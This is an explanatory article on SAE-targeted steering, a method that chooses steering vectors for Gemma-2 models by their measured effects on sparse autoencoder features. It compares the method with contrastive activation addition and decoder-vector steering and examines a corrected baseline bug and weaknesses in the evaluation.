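# SAE-targeted steering: choosing steering vectors by their measured effects on sparse autoencoder features

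## What is a steering vector, and why are its effects hard to predict?

SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS) is a method for changing what a language model writes by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while predicting the next word. The method uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to measure how such vectors change the text, then builds a vector that should make one chosen topic or style more prominent and change little else. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, November 2024) introduced the method, which came out of MATS 6.0, one round of a fellowship programme for AI safety research.

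### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers affect one another only through the stream, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

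Steering exploits this additive design. At one layer, while the model runs, the experimenter changes the residual stream h by the rule

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, usually of length 1, and α is the steering scale, which sets the intervention's strength. When α is zero, the model behaves as usual, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Later layers process the altered sum like any other input. In their main experiments, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy add the vector at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They add it at every token position, so the steering continues for as long as the model generates text.

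Prompting changes the words that go into the model and finetuning changes its weights, but steering changes neither. Part of its appeal is that it takes little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) needed less than five minutes on one GPU to make a steering vector, compared with ten minutes on two GPUs to finetune Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples. Chalnev and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that steering may be more robust than prompting, since users can often subvert the instructions in a prompt.

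Steering can be combined with prompting. In one test on Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues targeted corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes from the developers. The model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 with neither method, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for the behaviour, 0.83 with steering, and 0.93 with both.

### Two recipes for the vector

The rule h ← h + αv accepts any vector v, but almost all vectors are useless for steering. Before SAE-TS, there were two common ways to find a useful one.

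Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the recipe in the Llama 2 experiments, starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they show the behaviour. For corrigibility, one multiple-choice question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A is yes and option B is no. The experimenter runs the model once on the question followed by "(A)" and once on the same question followed by "(B)", records the residual stream at the answer letter both times, and subtracts. The question is identical in both runs, so most of what it contributes cancels out. Averaging over the whole set of pairs gives

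v = mean of [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

where a stands for the recorded activations. An earlier method, *Activation Addition*, took the difference from a single pair of prompts, and Panickssery and colleagues moved to hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. The result can be striking. When a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat with a sycophancy vector added calls it a great idea, and with the same vector subtracted it politely declines to recommend the diet. Chalnev and colleagues use a looser version of CAA as a baseline: they take a set of positive and a set of negative prompts, average the activations over all token positions in each, and subtract one mean from the other.

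The other recipe needs no contrasting examples, but it does need a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a plain account of its two halves. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a long list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list belongs to one feature of the dictionary and records how active that feature is. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

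x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

The vector dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, a direction in the residual stream, and b is a constant offset. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising feature activations, which keeps the list sparse. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had about 34 million features. An average of fewer than 300 were active per token, and the rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

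Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active. Many labels are surprisingly specific. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had its strongest activations almost entirely on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. SAE feature steering uses a feature's decoder vector as the steering vector, v = dᵢ. Someone who wants a model to talk about weddings searches the dictionary for a wedding feature and adds its decoder vector to the model's activations.

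### What the recipes leave unchecked

Both methods derive the vector from activations recorded while the model processes existing text. CAA finds a direction that separates two sets of examples, and SAE training finds directions that are useful for reconstructing activations. Neither method measures whether adding the direction causes the model to write about the intended thing.

A label can accurately describe where a feature is active and still be a poor guide to what the feature causes. For example, Chalnev and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the names of months, but steering with its decoder vector makes the model write the digits of years. The feature is active only on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January", which is usually followed by a year. They say they cherry-picked this example, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. *Steering grids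 for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) also distinguishes where a feature is active from what it causes, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the connection between how interpretable features are and how useful they are for steering as unclear.

CAA also sometimes misses its target, as its original results showed. On Llama 2 13B Chat without a system prompt, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Subtracting the vector gave 0.56. Later work suggests the problem is general. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means vectors, the same basic construction as CAA, for 67 behaviours in three open models. Depending on the model, between 15 and 20 of the 67 vectors failed to shift their own behaviour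 reliably in the intended direction. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) likewise report that CAA moves behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. They connect this to the curvature of the model's behavioural loss, because steering along the most sharply curved directions reversed the intended effect in every condition they tested. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) offers a different hypothesis, that a CAA vector's reliability is limited by how well separated the positive and negative activations behind it are.

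A steering vector that has its intended effect may also have others. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology. Raising a feature for discussions of gender bias from the lowest to the highest setting that left the model's abilities mostly intact increased measured gender bias by 10% and measured age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted the model's answers about immigration by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration shifted them by only 3.9%. These results come from multiple-choice questions with ten samples each, so the exact figures are noisy, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the two immigration results.

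Ong and colleagues measured side effects much more broadly. They steered each behaviour whose vector worked, had another language model score the resulting text on all 67 behaviours, and counted the significant changes. In 33% to 50% of behaviour pairs, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other, which amounts to roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points.

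The similarity between steering vectors was a poor predictor of their side effects, with the best similarity measure explaining at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that the influence of one behaviour on another often differs from the reverse. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both effects correctly.

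These side effects do follow patterns, though. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of their variance. Ong and colleagues also learned from unsteered text how a push travels through the layers, and used this to predict whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease. They were right in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged. A vector's effects can therefore be predicted to a useful degree, provided the prediction takes into account how the model responds and not just the vector's geometry.

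### A narrow range: the Eiffel Tower experiment

The scale α also makes a vector's effects hard to predict. If α is too small, nothing visible happens, and if it is too large, the text degrades. Panickssery and colleagues had to limit their multipliers for this reason. The workable range also differs between vectors. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that features whose decoder vectors sit in a dense cluster change the model's behaviour at much smaller scales than features with few neighbours.

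In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) describes trying to make an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fixate on the Eiffel Tower. He was following Anthropic's May 2024 demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, in which researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought the bridge into everything and sometimes spoke as if it were the bridge. In layer 15, near the middle of Llama's 32 layers, Louapre found one clear candidate, feature 21576. Its label was clear because the passages that activated it most strongly all referred to the tower.

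He then added its decoder vector at a range of scales, with 50 prompts at each, and had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. Below a scale of 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, the answers began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. Above 10, the answers stopped mentioning the tower and decayed into strings such as "E E E E". The best scale was 8.5, about half the typical length of the activation vectors at that layer.

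Even this range varied with the prompt. When asked who it was, the model presented itself as a large metal structure at a scale of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the tower at 11. Louapre also couldn't reuse the setting Anthropic had reported, which was five to ten times a feature's maximum observed activation. For this feature, that would mean scales of roughly 25 to 50, but anything above 20 almost always broke the Llama model.

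At the best scale, over 400 fresh prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer scored 1.55 for fluency. On the harmonic mean of the three grades, the prompted model scored 1.67 and the steered model 0.44. Holding the feature at a fixed level instead of adding the vector made the tower appear more often without further harm to the writing, while steering eight tower features at once helped only marginally. This is one concept in one model, and Golden Gate Claude shows that a decoder vector can sometimes work very well. AxBench, a 2025 comparison of steering methods, also found that SAE steering performed poorly, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) has since argued that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. A wrong label cannot explain the Eiffel Tower result, because the feature did represent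 the tower. Adding its direction still gave mediocre text within a narrow band of scales.

Louapre found his setting by generating steered text and grading it, a step that both recipes omit. Chalnev and colleagues base SAE-TS on that step. SAE feature steering takes its vector from the SAE, whereas SAE-TS uses the SAE mainly to measure what a vector does. The steered model generates text, and the SAE is used to find which features are more active in that text than in ordinary output. These measurements would reveal, for example, that a "months" vector produces years. With measurements for many vectors, researchers can fit a map from vectors to effects and choose v for its effect on the text.

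## How does the method measure effects and build a vector from them?

### Measuring the change in the text

Chalnev and colleagues compare two collections of rollouts, which are pieces of text that the model generates from a given prompt. The steered model writes one collection and the unsteered model writes the other. They feed both collections back through the model, with no steering this time, and stop at layer 12. There an SAE turns the residual stream at each token into a list of feature activations f(x). Averaging over all rollouts and token positions, then subtracting, gives the vector's steering effects:

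y = mean of f(x) on steered text − mean of f(x) on unsteered text

The vector y has one entry per SAE feature. The entry is positive if the feature is more active in the steered text and negative if it is less active.

The SAE belongs to an open collection from Google DeepMind, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gemma Scope*. They count layers from zero, so layer 12 is the thirteenth of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Chalnev and colleagues steered with the decoder vector of each of the SAE's 16,384 features, generating 896 rollouts of 32 tokens for each. That makes 28,672 tokens per vector and about 470 million in total.

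The method removes the steering vector before feeding the finished text back through the model and encoding the activations with the SAE. If the vector were still in place, the SAE would partly detect the vector itself. Without it, a feature's activation can change only if steering altered the words. The procedure works for a steering vector from any source, including CAA.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, instead measures side effects inside the network, by adding a decoder vector at the last token of a fixed 48-token passage and recording which features change a few layers later. This captures the immediate disturbance but not what the model would write next. Duan aimed to predict such disturbances without steering, using statistics that are quick to compute, such as how crowded the decoder vector's neighbourhood is. The predictions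 beat simple baselines but were weakest for Gemma-2-2B, the model that Chalnev and colleagues mainly used.

The table sets the largest effects of the month feature that produces years, number 12904 in the dictionary, beside those of two other features.

| Decoder vector added | Features that rise most, with the change in average activation |
|---|---|
| Month after a day (12904) | No clear pattern, 6810 (4.58); the number two (1.38); space before a number (1.31); last digit of a year (0.98) |
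| Wedding (4230) | Wedding invitations and venues (2.42); the wedding feature itself (2.35); no clear pattern, 7507 (1.06) |
| The word "say" (15874) | No clear pattern, 6810 (1.57); no clear pattern, 7507 (1.48); "Hello" (0.82); start of a sentence giving a plan (0.65) |

The wedding vector does roughly what its label suggests. But the month feature is not among the ten features that its own decoder vector raises most, and most of those ten concern digits or years. The "say" vector raises features for what people tend to say and for opening quotation marks.

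Two features without a clear meaning, 6810 and 7507, appear repeatedly among the measured effects. Both are active on nearly half of all tokens, and 6810 is the most affected feature for two of the three vectors. Part of a steering vector's effect therefore seems largely unrelated to its topic, and the SAE-TS formula includes a correction for this.

Grouping features by their steering effects also gives different results from grouping them by their decoder vectors. In an early test on Gemma 1 2B, Chalnev and colleagues started from a wedding feature and repeatedly searched for similar ones, keeping those they judged to fit the theme. Searching by decoder vectors and searching by effects both found the same five features, including marriage, wife and husband. Decoder vectors added only parents and siblings, while effects added eleven more, such as the ceremony, the venue and the in-laws. These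 counts are only suggestive, because the researchers chose the features by hand and tested only one theme.

### Why not encode the steering vector itself?

Running a steering vector through an SAE's encoder gives a misleading picture of the vector's features, for reasons that Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*. The encoder can take the vector as input because it is in the same space as the activations that the SAE encodes, and this would take far less compute than generating thousands of tokens.

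They used CAA to make a corrigibility vector for layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE. The most active features were 4888 and 15603, with activations of 95.04 and 36.34. When they encoded a vector of zeros, the same two features were the most active, at 89.06 and 35.94, and the two vectors shared four of their top five features.

The encoder's formula accounts for this:

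f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc is a constant offset, and σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. For an ordinary activation vector x, W_enc x is large enough to affect the encoder's output. A CAA vector is much shorter, so the output depends mostly on b_enc.

Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share some components regardless of the text. For example, they are strongly negative along the direction of feature 4888, and the encoder's offset of 86.20 normally cancels this out. CAA subtracts one set of activations from another, which removes this shared component, so the offset has nothing to cancel however long the vector is.

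Another problem is that SAE activations cannot be negative, whereas a steering vector may work partly by suppressing features. Of the features active on the positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. The encoder gives such features a value of zero, and it can also activate features that point the opposite way. For example, feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector points away from it. Feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction to feature 14004 (cosine similarity −0.82), so the encoder gives it a positive activation, although neither set of prompts activates it much.

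The measurement in SAE-TS avoids both problems. The SAE encodes activations from text, which it was built to do, and the subtraction comes after the encoding, so effects can be negative. To interpret CAA vectors, Mayne and colleagues likewise propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small SAE on the activation differences themselves.

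Even a perfect decomposition, though, would list what a vector contains and not how the model responds to it.

### Fitting the effect approximator

Measuring one vector's effects doesn't tell anyone which vector would produce a desired effect. For that, Chalnev and colleagues fit an effect approximator, a linear function that predicts steering effects from a steering vector:

ŷ = xM + b

The steering vector x has one entry per dimension of the residual stream. The matrix M has a row for each of those dimensions and a column for each SAE feature, and b has one entry per feature. Writing M_j for the column that belongs to feature j, the predicted effect on that feature is

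ŷ_j = x · M_j + b_j

To get training data, they used the 16,384-feature SAE to measure the effects of 50,000 steering vectors. The vectors came from the decoder of a larger SAE at the same layer, with about 65,000 features, which gave them a wide variety of directions. They then chose M and b to minimise the mean squared error between predicted and observed effects. This error is a sum over features, so the fit amounts to a separate linear regression for each feature.

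The workable scale differs between vectors, so Chalnev and colleagues raised the scale of each training vector until the model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was 0.5 above its unsteered value. Every vector in the data therefore worsens the model's predictions by the same amount. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.5 means that the probability of the correct token falls to about 61% of its former value, on geometric average. The approximator's input does not include the scale. Each vector is rescaled to length 1 and paired with the effects it had at its original scale.

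Why should a linear function work at all? Duan gives the standard argument for small pushes. If φ_j(h) is the activation of a later feature j when the residual stream is h, then adding αd changes it by approximately

α ∇φ_j(h) · d

where ∇φ_j(h) is the direction in which the feature is most sensitive. This expression is linear in d. But the pushes in SAE-TS are large enough to damage the model's predictions, and their effects accumulate as the model goes on reading its own steered text. The argument makes a linear fit a reasonable thing to try, no more. Chalnev and colleagues judge the approximator by the steering vectors it produces, and report no figure for how accurately it predicts the effects of new ones.

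The approximator also cannot represent how a vector's effects change with scale. It has no input for scale, so it can only describe effects near the scale used for each vector in training. Scale can change the kind of effect as well as its size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes a feature in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B whose label is a disclaimer about being an AI. At one negative scale, the model stopped giving the disclaimer and began to speak as a collective "we".

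Collecting the data also takes a long time, and each layer needs its own. Partly for this reason, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, reused the published approximators and stayed at layer 12. M has columns only for the features of the SAE used to measure effects, so SAE-TS cannot target a concept that this SAE lacks. A variant called rotation steering is meant to get around this limit.

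### From the approximator to a steering vector

To target feature j, Chalnev and colleagues compute

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − λ Mb/‖Mb‖

and then rescale s to length 1. The bars denote a vector's length. They set λ to 1 in all their experiments, which gives the two parts equal weight.

The part with M_j is the unit vector with the largest predicted effect on feature j. The predicted effect is x · M_j + b_j, and b_j is the same for every x, so only the dot product matters. For a vector of length 1,

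x · M_j = ‖M_j‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between x and M_j. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the best x points exactly along M_j. Unlike the decoder vector of feature j, M_j comes from observed changes in text.

The term containing Mb deals with effects that have little to do with the target. Every training vector had length 1 and raised the loss by the same amount, so the offset b captures the effects that such steering tends to have whatever its direction. It is not the effect of leaving the model alone, which would be zero. Most entries of b are close to zero. The largest belong mainly to features active on many kinds of text, including several that respond to the start-of-text marker and one for repeated patterns. Features 6810 and 7507, which kept appearing in the earlier table, both have large positive entries.

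Multiplying M by b turns this list of effects into a direction in the residual stream, the sum of M's columns, each weighted by its entry in b. If the constant offset b is left out of the predictions, the unit vector along Mb has the predicted effects that line up most strongly with b. Subtracting Mb pushes against the common effects. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that some of these effects are signs of degraded text, in which case removing them should make the output more coherent. Steering with −Mb alone did raise their coherence scores.

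The correction weakens the vector's effect on the target feature. With λ = 1, the final vector keeps a fraction sin(φ/2) of the largest possible value of x · M_j, where φ is the angle between M_j and Mb. It keeps 71% if the two directions are at right angles, but only 26% if they are 30 degrees apart. The vector therefore loses most of its effect on a target that closely resembles the common effects of steering.

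Soo and colleagues extend the formula to a list of desired changes, t, by replacing M_j with Mt. SAE-TS is the case in which t has a single non-zero entry.

Surprisingly for a method meant to minimise side effects, the formula has no term that penalises the other features individually. Apart from the target's own column, M enters only through Mb. Nothing in the formula therefore stops a feature from rising if it usually rises with the target but has a small entry in b.

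### A worked example

Take a residual stream with two dimensions and an SAE with three features. Feature 1 is the target. Let

M_1 = (3, 4), M_2 = (4, 0), M_3 = (0, 1), b = (0, 1, 0)

Feature 2 is the troublesome one because it responds strongly to the first dimension, which the target also uses, and tends to rise by 1 regardless of the steering direction.

M_1 has length 5, so the unit vector along it is (0.6, 0.8). This vector raises the target by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, the most any unit vector can. It also raises feature 2 by 0.6 × 4 + 1 = 3.4 and feature 3 by 0.8.

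For SAE-TS, only the second entry of b is non-zero, so Mb is M_2, or (4, 0), and its unit vector is (1, 0). Subtracting gives (0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.8), which is about (−0.45, 0.89) when rescaled to length 1. The target now rises by about 2.24, less than half as much as before. The correction is too large, so feature 2 falls 0.79 below its level in unsteered text.

An obvious alternative is to ask for exactly the desired result. Set the desired effects to t = (1, 0, 0), meaning a rise in feature 1 and no change elsewhere, and find the x for which xM comes closest to t in squared error. The pseudoinverse of M, a generalisation of the matrix inverse to matrices that are not square, gives the answer:

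x = tMᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

This formula holds when the rows of M are linearly independent, as they are here. The product tMᵀ is just M_1 written as a row, so the method starts from the same direction as SAE-TS and then adjusts it to take account of every feature. In the example,

MMᵀ = [25 12; 12 17], (MMᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/281) [17 −12; −12 25]

with a semicolon separating the rows of each matrix. This gives x = (3, 64)/281, which points along (0.05, 1.00) after rescaling. It hardly uses the first dimension, where feature 2 is so sensitive.

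| Vector | Direction | Feature 1 (target) | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_1 alone | (0.60, 0.80) | 5.00 | 3.40 | 0.80 |
| SAE-TS | (−0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | −0.79 | 0.89 |
| Pseudoinverse | (0.05, 1.00) | 4.14 | 1.19 | 1.00 |

All the predictions include the offset b. The pseudoinverse keeps 83% of the largest possible effect on the target. The direction itself contributes only 0.19 of the 1.19 rise in feature 2, and the offset contributes the rest. The ratio of the target's rise to the combined size of the other two effects (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 2.7 for the pseudoinverse, 1.9 for SAE-TS and 1.4 for M_1 alone. The pseudoinverse steered much worse than SAE-TS in Gemma-2-2B, despite its higher predicted ratio here.

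### Why ignoring the other features might work

Chalnev and colleagues attribute much of M_j's success to how they chose the steering scales. Suppose two directions both raise the target feature by 0.1 per unit of scale. The first disturbs little else, so its scale can reach 60 before the loss rises by 0.5, while the second disturbs many features and reaches the same loss at a scale of 20. The measured rise in the target is then 6 for the first direction and 2 for the second. Both vectors have length 1 in the fit, so the regression learns to favour the first. M_j therefore reflects how much the target rises for a given amount of damage, which penalises side effects even before the formula is applied.

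They present this as an intuition and don't test it. A direct test would fit a second approximator with the same scale for every vector and check whether its columns steer worse. The penalty is also indirect, because the loss adds up all the damage without distinguishing between features, so a side effect that hardly worsens the model's predictions is barely penalized.

The algebra suggests another reason why the pseudoinverse fails. Multiplying by (MMᵀ)⁻¹ magnifies the directions in which the predicted effects are weak. This is harmless in the small example, because the strongest direction has only about twice the effect of the weakest and the entries of M are exact. But a matrix fitted to noisy measurements of 16,384 features may have many directions with almost no measurable effect, where the estimates could be mostly noise. The pseudoinverse would amplify that noise, whereas SAE-TS never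 divides by these weak responses. Chalnev and colleagues do not test this possibility.

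## Did it beat other steering methods in the original tests?

On average, SAE-TS scored higher than CAA and SAE feature steering on both models that Chalnev and colleagues tested. But its lead over CAA is much smaller than they first reported, because their CAA code had a bug. On the smaller model, two of the nine topics account for most of the remaining lead.

### Nine topics and one combined score

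The tests used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, both base models, which continue a text and have no training in following instructions. Each completion began with "I think" and ran for 32 tokens. The nine targets were anger, Christian evangelism, conspiracy, French, London, love, praise, wanting to die and weddings, most of which appear in earlier work on steering. SAE feature steering and SAE-TS aimed at the same feature for each target, but the SAE for the 9B model had no feature for London alone, so the researchers mixed three related ones.

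For each method, topic and steering scale, the model wrote 256 completions. Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, then graded every completion from 1 to 10 on two criteria. The behavioural criterion depends on the topic. For weddings, it is whether the text contains discussion about a wedding. The coherence criterion is always whether the text is coherent and its grammar correct. Averaging each set of grades and rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 gives a behavioural score B and a coherence score C, and their product is the Behavioral*Coherence score:

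score = B × C

A method therefore gets no credit for fluent text on the wrong subject or gibberish about the right one. Unsteered text from Gemma-2-2B scored 0 for behaviour and 0.64 for coherence. A vector that always produced the target behaviour without changing coherence would score 0.64, so it is more useful to compare the results below with 0.64 than with 1.

Because the grades are averaged across completions before they are multiplied, a method can score above zero without producing a single completion that is both coherent and on topic. If half the completions are on topic but incoherent, and the other half are coherent but off topic, both averages are 0.5 and the score is 0.25. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining the grades for each response first, with a score of zero if any grade is zero, and then averaging. It is hard to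 say how much this flaw matters for SAE-TS, since it affects all the methods in the comparison.

Chalnev and colleagues report each method's best score over all the scales they tried. This is fair to methods that need different scales, but a user would have to find the best scale by generating and grading text before getting these results. Sampling noise is a smaller concern. With 256 completions, the standard error of B or C is at most about 0.03, so noise could explain a gap of a few hundredths on a single topic, but not one of several tenths. The researchers also repeated the 2B test with "Surprisingly," as the opening and got qualitatively similar results.

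### A bug in the baseline

Chalnev and colleagues posted their first version on 4 November 2024 and a corrected one on 21 November, after an outside GitHub user found a bug in the code for CAA. In the corrected version, they thank the user but don't describe the bug. The table shows the average over the nine topics, both before and after the correction for the 2B model, but only after it for the 9B model.

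| Model and version | SAE-TS | CAA | SAE feature steering | Lead of SAE-TS over CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, version 1 | 0.3675 | 0.1228 | 0.1280 | 0.245 |
| Gemma-2-2B, version 2 | 0.3600 | 0.2165 | 0.1290 | 0.144 |
| Gemma-2-9B, version 2 | 0.3376 | 0.2531 | 0.2184 | 0.085 |

On 2B, the correction removed about two fifths of SAE-TS's lead over CAA. Almost all of that came from the rise in CAA's score, as the other two methods' scores barely changed. SAE-TS had scored three times as high as CAA, and now it scores 1.7 times as high. The correction also made CAA clearly the stronger baseline, and so the more important comparison for SAE-TS. In version 1, CAA had scored slightly lower than using a decoder vector directly. The corrected CAA figure seems sound, since Soo and colleagues got an average of 0.2201 when they reran the nine topics.

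The results changed more on Gemma-2-9B. In version 1, SAE-TS was the best method on eight of the nine topics. In version 2, CAA wins four topics and ties one, so SAE-TS wins at most four. SAE-TS still has a higher average, by 0.085, because its wins are larger. Since it is level or behind on five topics, it must lead by at least 0.19 on average on the other four. These results therefore give little reason to expect SAE-TS to beat CAA when steering Gemma-2-9B towards a new topic, though they suggest that it may win by a lot where it does.

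London and weddings also account for about two thirds of the 2B lead in version 2, up from about two fifths in version 1. On the other seven topics, the average lead fell from 0.19 to roughly 0.06, which is small enough that different topics or better CAA prompts could easily erase it.

London is the largest win for SAE-TS, and there are reasons not to dismiss it as an outlier. In version 1, where Chalnev and colleagues discuss the case, SAE-TS scored 0.5753 on London, about 90% of the 0.64 yardstick, while SAE feature steering scored 0.0073 with the same target feature. That feature is active on London, but adding its decoder vector did not make the model write about London, even at high scales. This is the same kind of failure as the month feature that produces years, and it is the kind SAE-TS was built to solve. Choosing a vector by its measured effects fixed it here. But London is only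 one topic, and nine hand-picked topics cannot show how often a decoder vector fails this badly.

CAA's failure on London is harder to interpret. Chalnev and colleagues write that it produces no mentions of London even at high scales, but one of their sample completions, at a scale of 100, contains the word in a remark about a hotel's name. Other samples mention a boat trip on the Thames, a wharf and a pint. CAA seems to have steered the model toward topics related to London rather than London itself. Different prompts might have worked better, and a single prompt set can't show how much of the gap is due to the method.

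### Which part of the formula does the work?

The SAE-TS vector combines M_j, the target feature's column of the fitted matrix, with −Mb, a correction against the common effects of steering. The tests provide some evidence about each part, but they don't isolate either one.

The main evidence that measuring effects and fitting a linear map are not enough by themselves to give good steering vectors is the comparison with the pseudoinverse, which uses the same fitted matrix as SAE-TS but tries to keep every other feature unchanged. It averaged 0.1197 on 2B, a third of the SAE-TS score and slightly below SAE feature steering. In the version 1 figures it lost to SAE-TS on all nine topics, by varying margins. It was close on wanting to die, at 0.1630 against 0.1992, but far behind on weddings, at 0.0492 against 0.5500. On Christian evangelism it scored 0.0008, so in effect it did not work. How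 the vector is computed from the map therefore matters at least as much as the map itself, and the pseudoinverse did much worse even though it looks more principled.

Chalnev and colleagues also tested the correction by itself, steering the 2B model with −Mb alone, aimed at no topic, and comparing the result with steering by random vectors. With random vectors, coherence stayed level at first and then gradually fell, as one would expect. With −Mb, it rose from 0.64 to a peak of 0.72 at a scale of 60, then dropped quickly. Coherence rose similarly with the full SAE-TS vectors, to about 0.71, but not with either baseline.

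The rise in coherence scores is odd because steering disturbs the model. The correction may be suppressing signs of degraded text, but Chalnev and colleagues also raise the possibility that the scores reflect something else. Steering with −Mb fills the text with proper nouns. At a scale of 100, nearly every completion has one, and the samples mention a childhood in Atlanta, a Black Keys video and the film *Still Alice*. If the judge, gpt-4o-mini, tends to give higher coherence grades to text with names, part of the rise is an artefact.

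Work on other models suggests that a real improvement is possible. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improves a model's scores on tasks unrelated to the target, and that reversing the direction removes or reverses the gain. An easy, similar check here would be to steer with +Mb and see whether coherence falls faster than it does with random vectors. A faster fall would show that the direction matters, but human raters would have to grade some of the text to show whether the judge is right about it.

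*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared a different judge, OLMo2-32B, with human raters. On a scale from 0 to 2, they gave the same fluency grade to 1,004 of 1,188 texts and differed by two points on only 15. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.62 for fluency and 0.78 for whether the text expressed the target concept, where 1 is perfect. Judges of this kind are thus usable but noisier on fluency than on topic. However, agreement across a mixed sample is weak evidence about whether a judge is biased towards one feature of the text, such as names, and the result may not apply to gpt-4o-mini.

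As a rough check, if the whole rise from 0.64 to 0.72 were an artefact of this bias and inflated every SAE-TS score in proportion, the 2B average would fall from 0.36 to 0.32, still well above CAA's 0.2165. So the bias cannot explain the average lead through coherence alone. However, it might also raise the behavioural score, since London is itself a proper noun. One of the −Mb samples mentions London, although nothing in that vector targets it. The correction may therefore be helping SAE-TS somewhat on its best topic. Scoring −Mb alone on the London criterion would show whether it is.

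The most informative missing experiment would test the −Mb correction separately from M_j. Chalnev and colleagues don't report scores for M_j without the correction, or for the two baselines with it. If a CAA vector with the correction did as well as SAE-TS, most of SAE-TS's advantage would come from one general-purpose direction, and there would be less reason to fit a separate column for each feature.

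### London becomes a fashion show

At a scale of 100, the best scale for steering towards London, the SAE-TS completions are varied. One describes photographs at the National Portrait Gallery, another a family home in north London, and a third a new series of *Sherlock*. A fourth is about fashion in New York. At 160 and above, the completions are almost entirely about London's designers, fashion shows and art exhibitions, and words begin to run together.

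The behavioural score does not measure this narrowing. For London, it keeps rising with the scale to more than 0.9, because a text about a London fashion show counts as a text about London. The coherence score does fall, but the judge grades one completion at a time, so the score does not reflect how alike the completions are. A method could therefore lose much of its variety at moderate scales without scoring lower. Variety is not hard to measure. Macocco and colleagues turn each continuation into a vector that represents its meaning and average the similarity between all pairs, so a model stuck on one theme gets a high number. Chalnev and colleagues noticed the collapse by reading samples generated at a scale well above the best one. It is unknown whether milder versions occur at the scales used for the reported scores.

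### Coherence is a weak test for side effects

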